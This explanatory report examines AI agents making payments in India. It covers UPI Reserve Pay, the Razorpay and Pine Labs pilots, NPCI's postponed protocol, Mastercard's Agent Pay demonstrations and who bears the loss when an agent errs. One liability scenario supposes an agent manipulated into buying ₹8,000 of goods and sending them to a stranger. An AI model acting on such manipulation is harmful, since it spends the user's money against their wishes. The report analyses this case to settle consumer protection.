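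None of these measures fully resolves the question deputy governor Swaminathan J. raised in December about agents that use valid credentials for purchases the customer did not intend. He did indicate what the central bank expects when he said, according to IANS, "Institutions may delegate tasks to technology, but they cannot delegate responsibility for the consequences." Rediff's *RBI Deputy Governor Calls For Stronger AI Safeguards* (2026) reports the same warning, along with his concern that similar AI models could respond to market events in the same way and worsen financial instability.

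The principle is easy to apply when a bank runs the agent, but its application is much less clear when a customer chooses another company's assistant, because the bank hasn't delegated anything. A speech also doesn't create a legal duty, so the outcome of a dispute still depends on the existing rules.

### If the agent orders the wrong item

The customer who asked for 100 ml of perfume and received 30 ml for ₹4,400 will probably bear the loss if they saw the order and approved it with a passkey. The bank followed the two-factor rule, nobody committed fraud, and the shop sent what the agent had ordered. The customer can ask to return the bottle, but the shop may refuse if it has been opened.

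If the agent paid without the customer's approval, the issuer is probably responsible, because a one-off domestic card payment normally needs two-factor authentication. The amount it would owe is open to argument, because the customer has a bottle of perfume worth something and the directions don't explain how to calculate the loss from an unwanted purchase. If the customer had given the agent a gift card exempt from the two-factor rule, the issuer wouldn't owe this compensation.

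The RBI's payment rules give the customer no clear claim against the company that made the agent, even though it is the obvious party to blame. The customer could complain under general consumer law that the company provided a faulty service. The result might depend on the agent's terms of use and on whether the customer's request was clear. For a ₹4,400 purchase, a refund policy from the company would be much simpler than a legal case.

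### If a manipulated agent orders for someone else

Suppose someone manipulates the agent into buying ₹8,000 of cosmetics and sending them to a stranger. If the payment went through without the required two authentication factors, the issuer owes the customer the full ₹8,000, regardless of the manipulation.

Liability is harder to settle if the customer touched the fingerprint sensor after seeing only the shop's name and the amount. The payment followed the two-factor rule, so the issuer's automatic duty doesn't apply. Under the 2017 framework, the bank could argue that the customer authorised the purchase. From January 2027, the customer has a better argument, because the new framework covers a wider range of fraud and the bank must prove that the customer is liable.

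The bank might still claim that the customer was negligent, since typing a card number into an unknown agent resembles sharing payment credentials with a stranger. That argument is weaker if the customer enrolled the card through Agent Pay, with a token meant for that agent, because the bank itself approved the agent's access. But the available accounts of the new rules don't mention agents, so banks, and perhaps eventually courts, will have to decide what counts as negligence.

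The customer also has to notice the fraud in time. Someone who expects an agent to make purchases may ignore a payment alert and discover the problem only when nothing arrives, perhaps more than five days later. If the bank then rejects the claim, the compensation scheme for small losses might cover part of the ₹8,000. The scheme's funding may not suit this case, though. A contribution from the receiving bank makes sense when that bank has given a fraudster an account, but here it would have received the money for an honest merchant's sale.

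The merchant has sent the goods to the address it was given, so it would dispute a chargeback. If it used 3-D Secure, the issuer would normally bear the fraud loss. If it relied on the agent's check instead, the loss could fall on the merchant, the issuer or the agent company, depending on Mastercard's rules and the contracts between them.

### If the merchant delivers something different

If the agent orders the correct 100 ml bottle but the shop sends 30 ml, the shop should pay, as it would if a person had placed the order. Under India's 2020 e-commerce rules, a seller can't refuse a refund when the goods don't match what it advertised or agreed to supply. If the shop still refuses, the customer can ask the issuer for a chargeback.

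Signed records can show what the merchant agreed to sell, but not what was in the parcel. Khan, Habiba and Khan (2026), in *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce*, point out that AP2 doesn't specify whether the product shown to the shopper matches the one delivered. The customer would still need ordinary evidence, such as a photograph of the bottle and its packaging.

The customer also has to know what the agent ordered. When a 30 ml bottle arrives instead of a 100 ml one, the customer probably bears the loss if the agent chose the wrong size, but the merchant probably does if the shop packed the wrong one. The customer can't tell from the bottle which happened. If the merchant signed a checkout that specified 100 ml, the customer has a strong claim. Without a signed checkout, the customer may have only the agent's own account of the order, and the merchant can reply that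 the agent made the mistake.

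## AI-agent payments on UPI, India's bank transfer network

The New Delhi purchases used cards, but Indians make most of their digital payments through the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money directly between bank accounts. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs both UPI and RuPay, a card network that competes with Mastercard and Visa. By the time of the summit, UPI had two features that could let software spend up to a limit without a PIN for each purchase, and companies had been testing them with AI agents for four months.

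### How UPI compares with cards

To pay by UPI, a customer links a bank account to a phone app, scans a shop's QR code or picks UPI at an online checkout, and enters a PIN. NPCI passes the request between the two banks. The customer's bank checks the PIN and debits the account, and the shop's bank credits the shop. Both sides normally get confirmation within seconds. A small shop needs only a printed code to accept payments. In July 2026 India had about 803 million of these codes and 10 million card terminals, according to the July edition of RBI's *Payment System Indicators* (2026).

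That edition and the February edition of RBI's *Payment System Indicators* (2026) give UPI and card totals for the same months:

| Month in 2026 | UPI payments | Card payments | UPI value | Card value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 20.39 billion | 586 million | ₹26.8 trillion | ₹2.1 trillion |
| July | 23.66 billion | 707 million | ₹29.9 trillion | ₹2.5 trillion |

In July there were about 33 UPI payments for every card payment. The total value of UPI payments was only about 12 times that of card payments, because the average card payment was larger, at about ₹3,480 compared with ₹1,260 on UPI.

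UPI then set a record of 24.51 billion payments in August, worth ₹29.82 trillion, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UPI Sets New Volume Record at 24.51 Billion Transactions in August* (2026). Outlook Money's *UPI transaction count hits record high in August* (2026) put the daily average at 791 million, so UPI handled more payments on an average day in August than Indian cards did in all of July. UPI made up 86.7 per cent of India's payment transactions in the first half of the year, according to IANS's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026).

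These figures exaggerate UPI's lead in shopping because they include money people send to friends and relatives. The number of credit card payments also rose by 24 per cent between July 2025 and July 2026, compared with 22 per cent for UPI payments, while debit card payments fell by 9 per cent. About 60 per cent of card spending in July 2026 took place away from shop terminals, a category that includes online shopping. Mastercard is therefore competing for a fairly small share of India's payments but a large amount of online spending.

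### Reserve Pay and UPI Circle

Reserve Pay lets a customer set aside money for one merchant, which can then collect several payments from it. The customer chooses an amount, an end date and an account, and enters a UPI PIN. The bank blocks the money, which the customer still owns but can't spend elsewhere. According to NPCI's *Brand Guideline* for the feature, customers can also reserve money from a credit card or credit line linked to UPI.

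Customers can reserve up to ₹10,000 for up to 90 days, according to Razorpay. Apetrei's figure of $105.44 is apparently the same limit in dollars. According to NPCI, customers must get a notification whenever a merchant takes money from the reserve, and they can change or cancel the reserve in the merchant's app or their UPI app.

The RBI seems comfortable with one PIN covering several later payments, despite its general two-factor rule. Its governor, Sanjay Malhotra, announced Reserve Pay at the Global Fintech Fest in Mumbai in October 2025 (FinTech BizNews, *New Gen Digital Payment Initiatives Unveiled*, 2025).

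It is less clear how many people can use Reserve Pay. Pine Labs' undated *UPI Reserve Pay (SBMD) FAQs* lists Paytm, Navi and BHIM as the apps that support it, and PhonePe and Google Pay as "coming soon". PhonePe and Google Pay handle most UPI payments, so Reserve Pay can't reach most UPI users until both support it.

UPI Circle lets an account holder give someone else permission to pay from the account. The account holder can let that person spend up to a limit or approve each payment with a PIN. NPCI introduced it for "secondary users", such as a relative without a bank account, and later extended it to connected devices and "software profiles", according to Lawrbit's *What's New in UPI*. An AI agent could be one of those profiles.

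NPCI developed both features before the AI trials began. Its list of circulars shows that it introduced UPI Circle and the blocking system behind Reserve Pay in the 2024–25 financial year. The blocking system was originally called Single Block Multiple Debits, and payment companies still call it SBMD.

With Reserve Pay, the agent doesn't need anything like Mastercard's agentic token. It places an order, and the merchant collects the money from the reserve. Cashfree's *Reserve Pay* describes merchants taking part of the reserved amount for each product or service they deliver. The bank can check that the merchant has stayed within the limit, but this check doesn't show whether an agent placed the order, or which one. The bank may therefore be unable to distinguish an agent's mistake from an ordinary order by the customer.

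### Four grocery orders from one reserve

Suppose a customer wants an agent to buy groceries from Instamart during June. The customer reserves ₹3,000 until the end of the month and enters a PIN once.

| Date | What happens | Amount taken | Left in the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | The customer sets up the reserve | None | ₹3,000 |
| 4 June | The agent orders groceries | ₹640 | ₹2,360 |
| 12 June | The agent orders again | ₹820 | ₹1,540 |
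| 21 June | The agent places a larger order | ₹1,150 | ₹390 |
| 26 June | The agent tries to spend ₹560 | None, because too little is left | ₹390 |
| 30 June | The reserve expires | None | The bank unblocks ₹390 |

If the customer used a bank card through Agent Pay, they would probably have to approve each of the three successful orders, for example with a fingerprint. This takes more work but gives them three chances to notice that the agent has chosen the wrong rice. With Reserve Pay, they learn about the wrong rice from a notification after the merchant has taken the money. They can cancel the reserve before the next order, but they have to ask Instamart to refund the first one.

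Even an agent that made unwanted purchases all month could spend no more than ₹3,000 from the reserve, and only at Instamart. An agent with a card token and no enforced limit could spend more if the customer approved every prompt without reading it.

Reserve Pay also suits purchases that depend on timing. If the perfume shop accepted it, the shopper waiting for a price below ₹4,500 could reserve that amount on Monday, and the agent could make the purchase on Thursday even if the shopper was asleep.

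Reserving money with each merchant is much less convenient for comparing shops. An agent that might buy groceries from any of five shops would need five reserves. At ₹3,000 each, they would tie up ₹15,000 of the customer's money, even if the agent spent only ₹2,000. javajack's *NPCI Circulars*, an AI-generated index and so a weak source, says a customer can have only one active reserve with each merchant. UPI Circle might work better because the customer doesn't have to choose the shops in advance, but an agent with broader permission can make mistakes at more shops.

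Reserve Pay can't cover a purchase above ₹10,000, and it works only at shops that have added it, whereas Mastercard designed its agentic token to work in an ordinary card form. Cards may therefore be more useful for an agent that shops at many stores or buys expensive things, even if UPI is better for weekly groceries.

### Razorpay's pilot with ChatGPT

On 9 October 2025, NPCI, Razorpay and OpenAI announced a pilot that let people shop and pay through UPI inside ChatGPT, according to NewsX's *India rolls out pilot for e-commerce payments via ChatGPT* (2025). Razorpay said the pilot involved Axis Bank and Airtel Payments Bank, and that the online grocer Bigbasket was one of the first merchants. BusinessGhana's *India pilots AI chatbot-led e-commerce with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in the mix*, a copy of a TechCrunch report, names the phone company Vi as another of the first merchants.

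Razorpay showed the system at the Global Fintech Fest. The demonstrations covered shopping on Bigbasket and topping up a mobile plan, according to Electronic Payments International. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UPI Meets ChatGPT in India's Agentic Payments Pilot* explains that the pilot combined UPI Circle with Reserve Pay to let users approve an agent and a spending limit in advance.

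Axis Bank, Razorpay and Vi were therefore working on agent payments over UPI before they took part in Mastercard's demonstration. None had to choose between UPI and cards. An aggregator like Razorpay can earn money from either, and so can a bank that issues credit cards and holds customers' accounts.

The companies said they wanted to learn how the service could expand to other kinds of purchases and how agents could use UPI "to autonomously complete transactions on behalf of users", in a joint statement quoted in Deccan Herald's *NPCI, RazorPay roll out pilot for ChatGPT Agentic AI-powered UPI payments* (2025). The October reports do not give the number of users or payments.

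Razorpay's chief executive, Harshil Mathur, told TechCrunch that the company had also completed trials with Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. He said both would be available to consumers within weeks, and he expected a broader release within a couple of months. Razorpay did not announce the Claude version until more than four months later, and then only as a small pilot.

### The Claude pilot at the summit

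On 20 February, three days after Mastercard's demonstration, Razorpay and NPCI announced the Claude version, which covered Zomato, Swiggy and Zepto (Razorpay, 2026). Razorpay limited the pilot to a closed group and invited others to sign up for early access.

The pilot ran on Reserve Pay. In an example from Entrackr, a user asks Claude for samosas and chai for their team from a favourite restaurant near the office. Claude shows the options on Zomato, the user confirms, and Claude places the order without asking for a PIN.

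The user therefore stays involved, even though Razorpay described removing the need for repeated human approval. But confirming an order in a chat protects the user less than entering a PIN. The customer's bank checks the PIN, so an agent can't complete an ordinary UPI payment without it. In the example, the user confirms the order to Claude. If an agent misunderstood the answer or never asked, the merchant could still collect the money as long as the order was within the limit.

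Since Swiggy's public interface began accepting UPI in July, its customers have not had to join Razorpay's pilot to pay in a chat.

### Pine Labs' P3P

Pine Labs, an Indian payments company, went further in June 2026 with P3P, a protocol that lets agents start payments on their own. "The consumer authorises once, upfront," the company said in ANI's *Pine Labs Launches AI Agentic Payment Protocol for Frictionless UPI Transactions* (2026). After that, the agent can choose a product, negotiate and pay.

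P3P combines several existing tools:

- UPI supplies the customer's advance permission. P3P can use either the system behind Reserve Pay or a One Time Mandate, which lets a customer approve a single future payment.
- A system called Grantex verifies the agent's identity, enforces spending limits and keeps records.
- HTTP 402, a web response code that means "payment required", gives a seller's computer a standard way to ask an agent for money.

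Gullak, an app for saving in digital gold, was the first company to use P3P. Its users can set a target price, and the agent buys gold when the price reaches it. This is similar to the perfume example, but grams of gold are nearly interchangeable. The agent can't choose the wrong size or an unreliable seller, so Gullak is a fairly easy test of whether an agent can shop alone.

Pine Labs said that payments needed "no human authentication", but this is true only of the later step, because the customer must first approve the mandate. ANI reports that Gullak is live on P3P, which makes the service sound more advanced than Razorpay's pilots, but doesn't say how many customers have used the agent or how much gold it has bought.

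| Project | Announced | First merchants | Who could use it | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Razorpay and NPCI with ChatGPT | 9 October 2025 | Bigbasket, Vi | Number of users not disclosed | Pilot |
| Razorpay and NPCI with Claude | 20 February 2026 | Zomato, Swiggy, Zepto | A closed group | Pilot, with a sign-up list |
| Pine Labs' P3P | 11 June 2026 | Gullak | Gullak's users; number not disclosed | Live at one merchant |

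### Whether Mastercard's purchases were India's first

Press coverage described the New Delhi purchases as India's first authenticated agentic commerce transactions. Mastercard seems to have claimed only that this was its own first. The web address of its press release, which Apetrei links to, includes the words "with its first authenticated agentic commerce transaction", and the headline probably does too.

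"Its" most naturally refers to Mastercard, although it could refer to India, which comes just before it in the address. If it refers to Mastercard, the claim can only be about the company's first such transaction in India, because Mastercard had already announced agent purchases in Australia. A journalist could easily have turned "its first" in India into "India's first".

The broader claim is wrong if it means that no AI agent had bought anything in India before, because Razorpay, NPCI and OpenAI had launched their ChatGPT pilot four months earlier. Limiting the claim to "authenticated" purchases doesn't make it correct, since UPI customers also prove their identity.

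The claim is stronger if "authenticated" means that the network verified the agent as well as the customer. Agent Pay includes a registry of approved agents, while NPCI had not launched one for UPI. But it is unclear whether any merchant in New Delhi checked an agent's signature, and Mastercard would be first under this definition partly because Mastercard chose it.

The purchases may also have been the first by an AI agent with cards from Indian banks. That would be an achievement, since Mastercard had to connect issuers, aggregators and merchants in a different system from UPI. But it is hard to confirm, because Visa or a bank could have run an earlier test without announcing it. It is safer to call these Mastercard's first announced agent purchases in India.

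Three days later, Razorpay made a similar claim, that AI in India could "for the first time" complete a purchase as well as help someone choose. This was also wrong, according to the company's own account of its work with ChatGPT.

### NPCI's plan for a shared agent protocol

Razorpay and Pine Labs each built their own way for agents to use UPI. NPCI has been developing a shared protocol, which Business Standard calls the Unified Agentic Protocol and other outlets call the Unified Agent Protocol (UAP). UAP would keep the existing UPI system and add checks on agents, according to Outlook Business' *India Plans AI-Powered UPI Payments Framework Through Unified Agent Protocol*.

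Agents would have to register and pass verification before they could use UPI, according to BW Businessworld's *India Eyes AI-powered UPI Payments As NPCI Develops Protocol For Agentic Transactions*. For each payment, the protocol would then check whether the agent was legitimate, what the customer had allowed it to do and how much it could spend. The main weakness of using Reserve Pay alone is that the bank may not know an agent is involved, and these checks would address it.

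According to Apetrei's summary of a Reuters report, the protocol would build on UPI Circle and Reserve Pay, and NPCI might change the ₹10,000 and 90-day limits for agents. Customers would set rules for when an agent could pay and how much. Merchants could connect directly, and the system would keep an audit trail. NPCI also planned rules on liability, but Reuters' sources did not describe them.

The first uses would probably be small, frequent purchases such as groceries. Later, an agent might buy something when it goes on sale or invest when a price reaches a set level. P3P already offers this kind of price-triggered investment for gold, so the main benefit of NPCI's protocol would be common rules rather than a new kind of purchase.

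A shared registry could also save work. Mastercard, Visa and American Express run separate approval programmes for agents, but NPCI alone operates UPI, so an agent company could register once and potentially reach every bank and app on the network. NPCI would then have great power over which agents could take part, and companies would need to know how it made those decisions and how to appeal. The published accounts don't cover either.

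### Why the September launch did not happen

Reuters reported on 1 September 2026 that NPCI was likely to unveil the protocol at the Global Fintech Fest the following week. Its three unnamed sources said agents would be able to make small payments without approval for each one, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026). Kanchwala cautioned in *India May Soon Let AI Agents Make UPI Payments Without Manual Approval* that NPCI had not formally confirmed the plan.

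NPCI had scheduled the launch for Thursday 10 September. Business Standard, citing five unnamed people, reported that NPCI told payment companies late on Wednesday that the launch would not go ahead. The protocol still needed clearance from the RBI. NPCI did not reply to the newspaper's questions.

Two of those people expected NPCI to spend the next few months addressing concerns before it asked for approval again. The concerns are how to protect users, the liability risks when an agent goes wrong, and how to govern a fast-changing technology. One person told Business Standard that the industry needed enforceable guidelines because the existing rules were written for human users.

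The late cancellation suggests that NPCI had expected clearance in time, or at least expected to announce the protocol without it. The delay doesn't necessarily mean that the RBI opposes agent payments. The central bank had already allowed Reserve Pay, and after the hold Business Standard still described P3P as available. A national standard is a bigger decision because a mistake in the rules could affect millions of UPI users, whereas in a small pilot a few users might lose money.

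By early December, neither NPCI nor the RBI had announced a new launch date or an approval. Deputy governor Swaminathan J.'s speech that month suggests that the RBI still had similar concerns, but he was discussing AI agents in general, so it isn't evidence of a decision about UPI.

### RuPay's protocol for cards

NPCI is also working on a RuPay Agentic Protocol for its own card network, according to Business Standard. The protocol would presumably compete in India with Mastercard's Agent Pay and Visa's equivalent. The newspaper mentions it in a single sentence, which doesn't give a launch date or explain how the protocol would identify agents or prove a cardholder's consent.

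RuPay may be able to let agents spend on credit without that protocol. According to javajack's index, customers can already use a RuPay credit card to fund Reserve Pay. A cardholder could therefore reserve ₹3,000 of credit at a grocery shop, enter a PIN once and let an agent place several orders.

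## Mastercard's demonstrations elsewhere and the step to everyday use

Mastercard works in more than 200 countries and territories, so it can develop an agent payment system once and offer it to banks almost everywhere, while NPCI is building one for India alone. Mastercard had introduced Agent Pay nearly ten months before demonstrating it in New Delhi, and some American cardholders could already use it by then.

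### From launch to the first American customers

Mastercard announced Agent Pay on 29 April 2025, with Microsoft as the most prominent partner. No agent had yet bought anything through it. In September, Mastercard said that Citi and U.S. Bank cardholders would get access first, followed by all U.S. Mastercard holders by the holiday season and other countries shortly afterwards.

On 30 October chief executive Michael Miebach told analysts that the first agentic transaction on the network had taken place "this quarter", according to Digital Commerce 360. He was presenting results for July to September, so he probably meant those months. By then Citi and U.S. Bank customers could use Agent Pay. Mastercard planned to add the remaining American issuers in November and start a global rollout in early 2026.

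Enabling a card only means that its issuer can handle a payment from an agent. The cardholder still needs an agent that supports Agent Pay and a shop that accepts purchases from that agent. So even if every American cardholder is enabled as promised, fewer people may actually pay this way.

Miebach also said that agent payments would be "very hard to do for local payment networks", but NPCI had started its ChatGPT pilot in India three weeks earlier.

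### A run of national firsts

Mastercard then announced a series of first purchases, market by market. The New Zealand announcement came on the same day as India's.

| Market | Announced in 2026 | Banks | Item bought | How the cardholder approved it | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 28 January | Commonwealth Bank, Westpac | Cinema tickets; lodging in Thredbo | Consent, method not stated | Authenticated; one partner called the trials controlled |
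| New Zealand | 17 February | Westpac | Cinema tickets; a Queenstown hotel | Consent, method not stated | Authenticated |
| India | 17 February | Axis Bank, RBL Bank | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Authenticated |
| Europe | 2 March | Santander | Not disclosed | Limits and permissions set in advance | Live, controlled |
| Singapore | 4 March | DBS, UOB | Ride to the airport | Passkey | Live, authenticated |
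| Malaysia | 4 March | CIMB, RHB | Ride from the airport | Passkey | Live, authenticated, controlled |
| South Korea | 17 March | None named | Ride from the airport | Not stated | Live, authenticated |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 24 March | 17 banks and processors | Make-up, groceries, books, digital goods | Consent, method for each purchase not stated | Live, controlled |
| Hong Kong | 27 March | HSBC, DBS Hong Kong | Ride to the airport | Passkey | Live, authenticated |

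The three descriptions can all apply to the same payment. Mastercard (2026) said that Santander's payment used the bank's live payment systems in a controlled environment, and that the pilot was not a commercial rollout. In Latin America, the company's regional president said the purchases were not "a lab exercise", while Mastercard (2026) said in the same announcement that all of them took place in controlled environments. Both statements can be true, because "live" seems to mean that real payment systems handled the purchase, and "controlled" that the companies decided who took part.

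Mastercard also tends to describe its demonstrations in stronger terms over time. In the New Zealand announcement, it called the Australian purchases a pilot. A month later, in South Korea, it listed Australia, New Zealand and India among its "launches". In April Mastercard (2026) announced the "successful rollout" of agentic transactions across several South-East Asian markets, which FutureCIO (2026) described as initial region-wide testing with UOB. A reader who saw only the later wording could easily think that Indian cardholders had been able to use Agent Pay since February.

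Two of the announcements give clues about who made the payments. In New Zealand, Mastercard said it had used a Westpac debit card itself. For Malaysia, Mastercard (2026) published a photograph of its vice chair, Tim Murphy, making the first transaction. Nobody has identified the cardholders in New Delhi, but these cases make it more likely that they were also insiders.

### How new the Indian purchases were

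The technology predated the Indian demonstration. Mastercard's first AI-agent purchases in the Asia-Pacific region were in Australia, and when it announced them, it also mentioned earlier pilots in the United Arab Emirates and Latin America. In India, Mastercard had been piloting one of the main parts, the payment passkey, since August 2024.

The Indian event stands out for the number of local companies involved, with four payment aggregators and merchants ranging from a grocery service to a phone network. Elsewhere, Mastercard mostly reused setups that had worked. The purchases in Australia and New Zealand involved the same payment processor, AI model and cinema chain. In Singapore, Malaysia, South Korea and Hong Kong, an agent from CardInfoLink booked an airport ride through hoppa each time.

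The Hong Kong booking is weak evidence that AI is ready for more everyday transactions, although Payment Expert's *Is Mastercard moving AI payments beyond e-commerce?* took it as a sign of this. It was the fourth airport ride with the same agent and company. Once an agent and a merchant work together, repeating the purchase with another bank's card mainly tests the new bank. Hong Kong was a better test of the banks, since Mastercard (2026) reported similar purchases with cards from four more issuers.

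India's list of merchants is closer to ordinary household spending than the lists from Mastercard's other demonstrations. The most similar purchases were in Latin America, where agents bought groceries and cosmetics, but those were spread over many countries. If Mastercard completed a purchase with every company it named in India, it did more local preparation there than in any other single country in the table.

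Mastercard also disclosed less about the New Delhi demonstration than about the one in Australia. There, it named the AI model (Matilda, from Maincode), the processor and the items, and stated that the issuer, the acquirer and the merchant could all see that an agent was paying. No account of the New Delhi demonstration confirms that the Indian merchants could see this.

### Staged purchases, pilots and general availability

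A payment system can go through three stages on its way to everyday use:

- **Staged purchase.** The companies choose the card, the agent, the merchant and the moment.
- **Pilot with real customers.** A limited group of people outside the companies spend their own money on things they want.
- **General availability.** Anyone with a suitable card and agent can use the service without an invitation.

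The middle stage is usually the most informative because it involves problems that a staged purchase can avoid. Real customers make vague requests, change their minds, ignore prompts and complain when the wrong thing arrives.

Based on public evidence, the United States is the only market discussed here where agent payments have reached general availability. Citi and U.S. Bank customers got access first, and other issuers were due to follow within weeks. Mastercard has since described its U.S. launch as complete.

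Every market in the table was still at the first stage in December 2026, as far as the companies have announced. Most of the evidence dates from the spring, so a bank could have begun a small customer pilot since then without publicity. The banks and Mastercard described the next steps in quite different ways:

- In Australia, a partner bank called the work "early, controlled trials". Westpac in New Zealand looked forward to offering the technology to customers "in the future".
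- Santander planned extended testing and further uses.
- In Malaysia, Mastercard promised commercial deployment in phases. In South Korea it said only that it aimed to commercialise the service.
- In Singapore, Mastercard planned to add more kinds of purchase, such as travel and entertainment.
- In Hong Kong, HSBC spoke of enabling its credit and debit card customers, the nearest any of these banks came to describing a customer service, but gave no date.

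Latin America shows that agent payments can be technically ready without being widely available. Mastercard's *Agentic Commerce* had promised a launch across the region from 2026, with issuers ready by February. By late March nearly all of the region's issuers could support agentic tokens, but the purchases Mastercard announced still took place under controlled conditions. In India, Mastercard named only two issuers.

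### What followed in India

By late August 2026, Mastercard's Indian newsroom had listed no consumer launch of Agent Pay. The entries after the demonstration cover a concert series, an advertising campaign and Lifestyle Navigator, an AI travel concierge that Mastercard launched with the travel company MakeMyTrip on 16 March. The concierge is the closest of these to agentic commerce, but Mastercard presented it as a way to plan trips and find offers, not as an agent that makes payments.

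None of those entries mentions Axis Bank or RBL Bank. Either bank might have run its own trial without involving Mastercard's press office, but neither is known to have offered Agent Pay to its customers.

News from the autumn suggests that companies were still preparing for purchases by agents. In October, PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported that merchants and processors were still getting ready, even though the American service was open. In India, Cashfree had a checkout for agents by November, as Hindustan Times reported. On 30 November, the headline of Business Today's *When AI shops for you* (2026) still described Indian payment companies as "preparing" for this kind of shopping, though the article's news was about the United Arab Emirates, where Mastercard had chosen the Indian platform CCAvenue to introduce its Click to Pay checkout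 to online shops.

Visa is also at the testing stage. It began its Agentic Ready programme in the Asia-Pacific region in April 2026, starting with issuers. By 18 November more than 100 issuers in ten markets had joined, according to Visa (2026). They were working in what Visa called a "controlled, production-grade environment", which sounds much like Mastercard's combination of live systems and controlled conditions.

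The November announcement extended the programme to companies that accept payments for merchants. These companies will test whether they can recognise trusted agents, process the agents' payments and deal with problems after the sale. The more than 50 participants include Razorpay and Pine Labs. Juspay is working with Visa to connect agents to merchants' products and checkouts. Visa expects more companies to join during 2027.

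Razorpay and Pine Labs, two of the four aggregators from the New Delhi demonstration, are therefore preparing for Visa's agents as well, which makes commercial sense because their merchants accept both Visa and Mastercard. Their preparations don't prove that Visa will launch in India soon. The announcement covers the whole region and doesn't specify whether India is one of the ten markets, and both companies also do business in South-East Asia.

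In early December 2026, Indian cardholders had no announced way to sign up for Agent Pay. UPI was further along, with pilots for invited users, an agent for buying gold at one merchant, and payments inside chats with Swiggy. However, NPCI had postponed its shared protocol for agents.

### India's data-storage rules

Any wider release in India must also satisfy the rules that Rajput emphasised at the summit. In April 2018 the RBI ordered payment companies to store full details of Indian payments only in India, except for the foreign part of cross-border payments. In July 2021 the RBI concluded that Mastercard had not complied and barred it from adding domestic customers to its network.

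The ban covered new credit, debit and prepaid cards. Existing cardholders could still use their cards, and RBL Bank and Mastercard ran a festive promotion for them in September 2021. The ban lasted about eleven months. On 17 June 2022, Mastercard welcomed the RBI's decision to let it resume adding customers "with immediate effect".

Agent payments create data that ordinary card payments do not, including the agent's identity, the shopper's request and perhaps a signed record of the shopper's limits. If Mastercard sends this data to the issuer with the payment, it seems to be part of the transaction and would presumably have to stay in India.

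The conversation with the agent is harder to classify. Suppose a customer in Pune asks an assistant for a particular perfume, and the AI model runs on servers in the United States. The chat includes the product, the price and possibly the delivery address, but it takes place before any payment, and the AI company may not count as a payment company. The 2018 order was not written with this case in mind. A cautious bank might want the agent's operator to keep the chat records in India too.

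Running the model inside the country would make this easier. In Australia, Mastercard described Matilda as a "sovereign" language model, meaning one that a country develops or controls itself. It is not known whether Mastercard used a similar model in New Delhi.

No public statement links the storage rules to the lack of an Indian launch, and India's two-factor rule is a more obvious obstacle. But Mastercard has already gone through eleven months when it couldn't add new Indian customers because of data storage, so it has good reason to settle where an agent's records will be kept before it opens the service to the public.

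### Agent Pay for Machines

In June 2026, while Indian shoppers were still waiting to use agent payments, Mastercard extended the programme with Agent Pay for Machines, which lets AI agents transact with each other, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026). The agent in the New Delhi demonstration had bought from shops that mostly serve people. With the newer service, a single human request may lead to many payments between agents.

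Mastercard (2026) gave the example of an entrepreneur opening a flower shop. The owner asks an agent to put the shop online and sets a budget. The agent buys a domain name, web hosting, images and checkout pages. Payments can use cards, bank accounts or stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar.

In *AI agents are shopping like never before*, Roberts (2026) described a related tool that Mastercard showed in October. In a promotional video, a granola bar maker gives an agent $400 to create and run a social media campaign. The agent pays for advertising space, music, images and a script. The tool uses x402, an open protocol that lets buyer and seller agree on a form of payment, such as a card or a stablecoin.

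Roberts expects such tools to make very small payments practical, for instance 50 cents for a piece of data. At that price, a $400 budget would cover 800 purchases. An Indian cardholder could not approve each of them with a fingerprint, so this kind of spending would need a new exemption from the two-factor rule on ordinary Indian cards. UPI's Reserve Pay comes closer to allowing it, but each reserve works with only one merchant.

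In *Earnings review*, Mastercard's chief financial officer, Mehra (2026), reported that Mastercard was working with more than 30 companies on the service by the end of July. The list of partners shows commercial interest, but neither Mehra nor Roberts reported how many payments AI agents had made.

### How much people buy through agents

The card networks have published very little data on agents' purchases, although they count every transaction and could in principle publish very good figures. Mehra put Mastercard's total for 2025 at more than 175 billion transactions without saying how many came from agents. According to Hobart-Williams's *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (2026), Visa processed 281 billion in its latest financial year and did not disclose an agentic share either.

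Discussing the coming financial year in late October, Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said that agentic commerce "all remains very small" compared with the rest of Visa's business, and that few consumers were using it yet. Visa has been promoting agent payments heavily and had nearly 50 AI partners live, so McInerney had good reason to announce a large number if he had one.

The best available estimate comes from research that Mastercard cited in July. It put agents' share of global e-commerce at 0.4 per cent of transactions and 0.2 per cent of value, Hobart-Williams reported, which means these purchases were worth roughly half as much as the average. The estimate is not a count from Mastercard's network. It covers "agent-mediated" purchases, which may include some where the agent found the product and a person paid in the usual way.

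Many more people use AI to look for things to buy. In Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index*, 48 per cent of online shoppers had used some form of AI for research. The two figures measure different things, a share of people and a share of purchases, but the gap between them suggests that most people who ask an AI for shopping advice still make the payment themselves.

The July estimate may already be too low because it predates Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, personal agents that arrived in the autumn and can shop for their users. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to the broadcaster CNA. OpenAI first offered Dots to customers on its more expensive plans, then opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December.

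Jorn Lambert, Mastercard's head of product, told Roberts that these agents were "a bit of a turning point". A year earlier, Lambert and others in the industry had expected agentic commerce to grow through technical protocols that took some skill to use. Agents that anyone can set up have changed that view. Roberts also wrote that Agent Pay lets Muse and similar agents buy from retailers and pay parking tickets.

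Lambert's explanation is plausible, but Mastercard gave no sales figures to support it, and people can have an account without buying anything. Roberts' own claim of an "unprecedented shopping spree" rests partly on payments over a blockchain, which may have little to do with groceries or cinema tickets bought by card. McInerney still expected a very small business even after both agents had launched. None of these figures is for India.

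People may also hold back because the agents are not reliable enough. On 5 November Visa (2026) published a test of 22 AI models from 12 laboratories on 15 shopping tasks, such as choosing a television. A model had to work out through conversation what the customer needed, give enough information to justify its choice, and decline to buy if nothing was suitable.

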